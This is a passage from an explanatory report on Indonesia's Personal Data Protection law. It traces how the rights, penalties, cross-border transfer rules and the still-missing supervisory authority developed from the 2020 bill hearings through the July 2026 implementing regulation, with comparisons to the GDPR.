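- Article 13: to obtain the data in a common electronic format and send them to another controller.

The bill had also included a right to choose processing under a pseudonym for certain purposes, which is missing from the Forum's list. It gave a controller 24 hours to correct an error and 48 hours to restrict processing. The law allows 72 hours for both, which is still much less than the month the GDPR normally allows.

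People exercise most of these rights by sending the controller a request. Harsono doubted that an ordinary Indonesian could write to Google and expect a reply, and suggested that a committee could pass such requests on. Wahyuningtyas wanted it to be as easy to correct or delete data as to agree to share it. The law requires a registered request, but it lets people ask the controller directly for deletion, without the court order that the older rules required and Makarim had criticised.

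Wahyuningtyas also objected to the bill's distinction between deleting data and destroying them, because a controller could restore deleted data if the data subject asked. She said whoever stored the data might look at them in the meantime. The law keeps the distinction. She and Makarim had both asked for a rule on children's consent, and Article 25 now requires the agreement of a parent or guardian, though the law sets no age.

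The bill gave people the right to object to automated decisions only if the decisions were connected with profiling. The law covers any decision based solely on automated processing, but only if it has legal consequences or a significant effect on the person. The law borrows both terms from the GDPR without defining them.

If an online lender's software rejects a loan application in Indonesia, the applicant may object afterwards. European regulators read the GDPR as forbidding such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, so a European lender needs one of these grounds before it uses the software.

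Article 15 lists exceptions to the rights, similar to those for controllers' duties, and adds one for statistics and scientific research. The bill's version was inconsistent because its exceptions did not cover the rights of access and correction, while another article released controllers from the matching duties. For example, a citizen would have had a right to see her tax file even when the tax office had no duty to show it to her.

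Wahyuningtyas argued that exceptions should be narrow and have their own safeguards. Her example was the EU's separate directive on police data, which requires authorities' requests for data to be written, reasoned and occasional. The bill provided only that the exceptions applied in carrying out a statute.

### Administrative, civil and criminal penalties

Rosadi linked penalties to accountability. She said a government body or company that failed to secure its data would face claims and legal problems, and would eventually have to pay a fairly high fine. She did not specify an amount or say how she would divide penalties between administrative and criminal law.

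Makarim wanted as little criminal punishment as possible, with civil and administrative remedies first. Wahyuningtyas asked for the administrative fine to have a stated amount, since the bill set no limit. The law caps it at 2% of the controller's annual revenue or sales. The authority can also issue a written warning, suspend processing or order the deletion of data. The bill listed compensation as an administrative sanction, but the Forum's list for the law does not include it, so a victim has to rely on the right to sue.

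The criminal penalties changed more. The table gives the maximum for each offence, with fines in billions of rupiah.

| Offence | Bill: individual | Bill: company | Law: individual | Law: company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful collection | 5 years or Rp 50 bn | Rp 150 bn | 5 years and/or Rp 5 bn | Rp 50 bn |
| Unlawful disclosure | 2 years or Rp 20 bn | Rp 60 bn | 4 years and/or Rp 4 bn | Rp 40 bn |
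| Unlawful use | 7 years or Rp 70 bn | Rp 210 bn | 5 years and/or Rp 5 bn | Rp 50 bn |
| Creating false data | 6 years or Rp 60 bn | Rp 180 bn | 6 years and/or Rp 6 bn | Rp 60 bn |
| Buying or selling data | 5 years or Rp 50 bn | Rp 150 bn | No separate offence listed | No separate offence listed |

Every maximum fine for companies is lower in the law than in the bill, because the basic fines fell sharply. This is so even though the law multiplies a company's fine by ten, where the bill multiplied it by three. However, the law also lets a court dissolve a company, a penalty the bill did not include.

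The bill's ban on buying and selling data had already puzzled Harsono, because the bill's notes said the ban did not cover "monetising" data. Under the law as passed, selling data would presumably count as unlawful disclosure or use.

Even so, the fines alarmed businesses. Ten days before the House passed the law, Ghifari (2022) wrote in *Data protection bill threatens firms with ‘exorbitant’ fines* that the planned rules posed a significant threat to companies.

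### What one company could pay

A company with annual revenue of Rp 1 trillion can face an administrative fine of up to 2% of that, or Rp 20 billion. If a court convicts it of unlawfully collecting data, the basic maximum fine of Rp 5 billion rises tenfold to Rp 50 billion.

The criminal fine is therefore the larger threat for this company. The maximum criminal fine is fixed, while the administrative ceiling grows with revenue and becomes the higher of the two when revenue exceeds Rp 2.5 trillion.

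The GDPR's maximum fine for the most serious breaches is 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 4% would be Rp 40 billion, but €20 million is Rp 400 billion at an assumed rate of Rp 20,000 to the euro. The European maximum is therefore 20 times the Indonesian maximum administrative fine. It is twice as high only for companies with turnover of at least €500 million, or Rp 10 trillion at that rate.

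For lesser breaches, including failure to report a leak, the GDPR's ceiling is 2% or €10 million. For this company, that ceiling would still be Rp 200 billion, ten times the Indonesian maximum. GDPR fines can also be based on the turnover of a whole corporate group, whereas the Forum describes the Indonesian percentage as applying to the controller's own revenue or sales.

These are maximums, and most fines under the GDPR are far smaller. The Indonesian law has no scale for fines below 2% and no procedure for appealing a fine. According to the Forum, it left both to later regulations.

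## Why did she link data transfers to an independent commission, and what has been built since 2022?

Rosadi told the committee that an independent commission was needed mainly because it would have to oversee the government as well as business and negotiate with the EU over data transfers. The 2020 bill provided for no such body and left oversight to the communications minister. The enacted law provides for an authority, but as of early November 2026 the president had not created it.

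### Outside government and business

In the DPR RI transcript, Rosadi first argued that the commission should be independent of both the government and companies because it would supervise both. She asked how a commission that was part of the government could oversee the government. Makarim agreed, since state administrations can abuse personal data just as corporations can, and he listed the missing commission among the bill's faults.

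Rizki Aulia Rahman Natakusumah, a committee member from the Democratic Party, asked whether she meant that the commission should be completely independent from the government, even if its money came from the state budget. She repeated that it should be outside the government but did not discuss its funding. That leaves a gap in her argument, because a ministry that controls a commission's budget can weaken it without giving it orders.

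### What the EU looks for

Her second argument concerned adequacy, the EU's finding that another country protects personal data well enough. Without this finding for Indonesia, a German retailer that wants to send customer records to a call centre in Bandung has to arrange extra safeguards for the transfer or find a call centre elsewhere.

Rosadi's example was Japan, which the EU had recently recognised. She expected Japan to start treating other countries as the EU does, so weak protection could cost Indonesia business outside Europe too. When Natakusumah asked her to be more concrete, she named three conditions:

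- The country's protection principles must match the EU's.
- It must have a commission that enforces them, and the Europeans want that commission to be independent.
- It must take an active part in international work on data protection.

Japan had needed two years of negotiation, which she described as one commission dealing with another. Later in the hearing, she said a ministry could not do this as an extra job because it would lack the staff and time.

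Her first two conditions are close to Article 45 of the GDPR, which refers to independent supervisory authorities that function effectively. The third is looser than the article, which concerns a country's international commitments more than its presence at conferences. She also left out the EU's review of how far public authorities can access personal data. That condition could be hard for Indonesia to meet because its law has wide exemptions for law enforcement and state administration. Indonesia therefore needs a commission for adequacy, but a commission alone would not be enough.

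The need for staff and time supports a dedicated body, but not necessarily an independent one, since a well-staffed office inside Kominfo could also have spent two years negotiating. The case for independence rests on the need to oversee the government and on the EU's condition.

### The case against a new commission

Natakusumah told the hearing that the minister had also spoken of an independent body in a recent meeting with the committee, but one under Kominfo. Rosadi acknowledged that several ministries opposed a new commission.

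Some legislators were hesitant too. Aryani agreed that the commission should be independent because it would also supervise the government, but she worried that continuing to add commissions would be inefficient. She asked whether the public information commission, which handles disputes over access to official information, could do the work. Nahlia asked whether the new body could begin inside Kominfo and separate later, and wanted to avoid overlap with existing cyber agencies. Even Sudibyo thought Indonesia had too many commissions, though he considered this one necessary.

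Rosadi was open to having the information commission handle data protection too. The academic draft had listed this and a separate body as options, and she pointed to Britain, where one office handles both freedom of information and data protection. She pictured a single commission with two chambers.

Makarim doubted that this would work in Indonesia. He said that the information commission had shown no understanding of information that the law exempts from disclosure, and that it was wholly inclined toward openness. If someone asked a district office for its list of welfare recipients, for instance, such a commission might think first of the public's right to know and only later of the people on the list. He would accept a merger if the members were balanced between openness and confidentiality, but as things stood, he felt forced to recommend a new body.

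Responding to Nahlia's idea of a gradual start, Rosadi said that Singapore and Malaysia had first placed their authorities under a communications ministry and separated them from it as cases increased. She thought Indonesia should not copy them because it had far more data and more complex problems. She wanted the commission in place from the beginning.

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia really fits her account. Singapore's commission became part of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, in 2016, and Malaysia's commissioner still answered to a minister in 2020. This history supports her conclusion better than her account does, because it suggests that an authority that starts under a ministry may stay there.

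Wahyuningtyas cared less about the form of the body than about whether it could show its independence in practice, for example when a ministry broke the law. Of the countries she had compared, only Taiwan had no dedicated authority. She and Rosadi both wanted the body to do more than punish. Rosadi mentioned public education, and Wahyuningtyas wanted confused companies to be able to ask it for advice.

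### What Articles 58 to 60 settled

After the hearing, Irine Yusiana Roba, a committee member from the PDI-P party, called an independent authority an absolute condition for protecting citizens' data (Rosyid, 2021, *Aggota DPR RI Irine Yusiana Roba*).

The law did not settle the matter. Article 58 has the president establish the authority, makes it answerable to the president, and leaves the details to a presidential regulation. Articles 59 and 60 set out its tasks and powers, which *Kebuntuan Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi dan Implikasinya terhadap Efektivitas UU PDP* (2026) summarises as making national policy, monitoring compliance, imposing administrative sanctions and settling disputes. Article 61 leaves the authority's procedures to a government regulation.

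These articles do not require the president to put the authority under a ministry, but they do not guarantee its independence either. The GDPR requires supervisory authorities to act with complete independence and forbids their members to take instructions from anyone. An Indonesian authority could be free of Kominfo and still answer to the president, who heads the government it oversees, which is the problem Rosadi had raised. A president could also redesign the authority without asking the House, since only a presidential regulation defines its structure.

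Petitioners later asked the Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) to review Article 61 and the clause in Article 58 that leaves the details to the president.

### Three routes for sending data abroad

Article 56 gives a controller three ways to send personal data out of Indonesia, in a fixed order. The controller must first check whether the destination protects data at least as well as Indonesia does. If not, it must make sure adequate and binding safeguards exist, such as a contract with the recipient. It may ask the data subject for consent only if both routes fail.

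Suppose the shoe shop in Surabaya wants to back up its customer records on servers in another country. If that country's protection is equal to Indonesia's, the shop can go ahead. If it is weaker, the shop needs a contract that binds the server company to protect the records. If it can't get such a contract, it has to ask its customers for consent.

The statute did not specify who decides whether a country's protection is equal, and it said little about what counts as a safeguard. The government filled in both points in July 2026 with Government Regulation 33 of 2026. The marketing news site PPC Land and *PDP Law Updates* (2026), a client note from the Indonesian law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, describe the regulation in detail. The table compares its rules with the GDPR's.

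| Route | Indonesia | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Protection in the destination | The supervisory authority assesses countries and keeps a list | The European Commission decides |
| Safeguards | Agreements between authorities, standard contract clauses, approved rules within a corporate group, other instruments the authority recognises | Similar, with codes of conduct and certification as well |
| Consent | Only for non-repetitive transfers that involve few people, with further conditions | Explicit consent after a warning about the risks |
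| Other grounds | None | Several, including the need to perform a contract with the person |

The shop could not rely on consent for a nightly backup of every customer's record, because the backup is repetitive and involves many people. Consent might work if a customer wanted the shop to send her measurements once to a shoemaker in Italy for one pair of shoes. The shop would still have to assess the risks, provide safeguards and notify the supervisory authority.

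Indonesia's conditions on consent are almost the same as those Article 49 of the GDPR sets for transfers that rest on a company's own compelling interests, without the person's agreement. Indonesia applies them even when the person has agreed. This makes consent harder to use than in Europe, and Indonesia has no separate exception for contracts to make up for it. A European travel agent can send a guest's name to a hotel abroad because the booking requires it, but an Indonesian agent has to use one of the three routes.

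The transfer rules have also come before the Constitutional Court, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia’s PDP Law Updates*, but the regulation still contains all three routes.

### The regulation of July 2026

President Prabowo Subianto signed the regulation on 16 July 2026, almost four years after the law took effect. It has 225 articles, three times as many as the bill that Harsono had found too thin. Copies began to circulate among lawyers only in late August, and Assegaf Hamzah & Partners noted on 2 September that the State Secretariat had not yet posted the regulation on its website. The firm still considered it valid, provided the circulating copy was authentic. Companies have until 16 January 2027 to comply.

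The regulation closes several gaps in the statute. The three-day deadline for reporting a leak starts when the controller has established the failure with certainty and on reasonable grounds. The law firm welcomes this because companies need time to investigate. The rule could also benefit a company that investigates slowly, although European regulators use a similar test of reasonable certainty. Processors must now tell the controller about a leak at the first opportunity, which closes the gap Wahyuningtyas found in the bill.

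Some of the new rules address complaints from the 2020 hearing. Wahyuningtyas had described a transport app whose customers had to accept marketing by its affiliates or stop using it. Under the regulation, consent is ambiguous, and so not valid, if a company bundles it with its general terms and conditions. The rules on marketing offers also prohibit a company from giving worse service to someone who refuses consent, unless the service needs the data. The app's customers should therefore be able to refuse the marketing and still book rides.

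The regulation also follows the Constitutional Court on data protection officers. In 2025 the court accepted that an organisation must appoint one if it meets any of the three conditions in Article 53, so the word "and" in that article can no longer be read as requiring all three.

By PPC Land's count, the regulation refers 30 times to rules that the supervisory authority has yet to write. These include the standard contract clauses, the method for assessing other countries and the procedure for imposing sanctions. Until those rules exist, Article 223 lets organisations process data as long as they do not violate the regulation itself.

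### An authority that exists only in draft

*Kebuntuan Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi* attributes the authority's absence in mid-2025 to the lack of a government regulation on its structure, working methods and funding. This can't be the whole explanation, because Article 58 assigns the authority's design to a presidential regulation, and the authority still did not exist after the government regulation came out.

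Antara News' *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026) reported on 22 July that officials were finalising an authority that would work independently. The next day, Liputan6's *Pemerintah Siapkan Lembaga Independen Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2026) quoted the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, as saying it would not operate under Komdigi, as Kominfo is now called. This reverses the plan that Natakusumah described in 2020 and moves the government part of the way towards Rosadi's position.

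The timetable has slipped again since then. In August the presidential regulation was reportedly about two months from completion. On 4 November, Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) reported that the draft was final and had gone to the president, and that the ministry was preparing a task force before the authority is created.

The delay matters most for transfers. The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026) predicts that the regulation will make transfers easier, and it may eventually do so. For now, nobody can put a country on the list, issue the standard clauses or approve a corporate group's internal rules. Even the consent route requires notifying the authority. The shoe shop could sign its own contract with the server company and rely on Article 223, but it can't be sure the future authority will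 accept it.

Rosadi argued in 2020 that Indonesia needed a commission to receive Europeans' data. Under the 2026 regulation, Indonesian companies also need one to send data abroad.

Enforcement has the same problem. Companies that break the regulation will be liable to administrative sanctions from 16 January 2027, but the body meant to impose them may not exist by then. The police and courts can still apply the law's criminal provisions.

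The law didn't impose the full independence Rosadi demanded. It left the president free to choose a simpler model, and four years still passed without an authority. One could argue that her demand made the delay worse, and that an office inside Kominfo could have started work in 2022, issuing standard clauses and handling complaints about companies. However, that office would have been poorly placed to investigate Kominfo or other ministries, and it might not have satisfied the EU.

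### Promises to the United States and talks with the EU

Indonesia has meanwhile made promises about data transfers, which the authority is supposed to assess. In a trade framework announced in July 2025, it committed to recognising the United States as a country with adequate data protection. The two countries' Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, dated 19 February 2026, also contains commitments on data transfers, according to Rajah & Tann Asia.

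Article 168 of the regulation requires the authority to consider whether a country has data protection legislation, a supervisory authority and international commitments. These are nearly the same as the three EU conditions that Rosadi described to the committee. The United States has no general federal data protection law and no dedicated federal data protection authority. In 2023, the EU recognised American protection only for companies that join a special framework.

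The authority must weigh these points but need not treat each as a requirement, so it could still approve the United States. But it would answer to the president while judging a promise the government had already made, which is another reason for the independence Rosadi wanted. Indonesia would also currently do badly on its own test, since it has no supervisory authority.

The EU concluded trade negotiations with Indonesia in September 2025, but it decides on adequacy separately from trade agreements. Indonesia would still have to go through the assessment that Rosadi described, and the authority she expected to negotiate adequacy does not exist yet. South Korea, whose case was pending when she spoke, received its adequacy decision in December 2021.

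### Her views since the law passed

Rosadi's best-documented remarks since enactment come from a September 2023 seminar, when organisations still had a year to adjust to the law. She spoke about trust, common standards and the effect of AI on personal data. The first two had been part of her case in 2020, but AI was a newer concern. The 2026 regulation partly covers AI, since its official notes list AI and machine learning as examples of new technology that requires an impact assessment before a controller uses it.

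She wrote about the supervisory authority again in 2025, in her article with Putri and Rubiati on children's data. The article appeared before the regulation, so its account of the Indonesian rules is partly out of date. The regulation now defines a child as anyone under 18 but leaves the authority to set the details of how companies verify a parent's consent.

No public statement by Rosadi on the regulation itself, the draft presidential regulation or the commitments to the United States has come to light.
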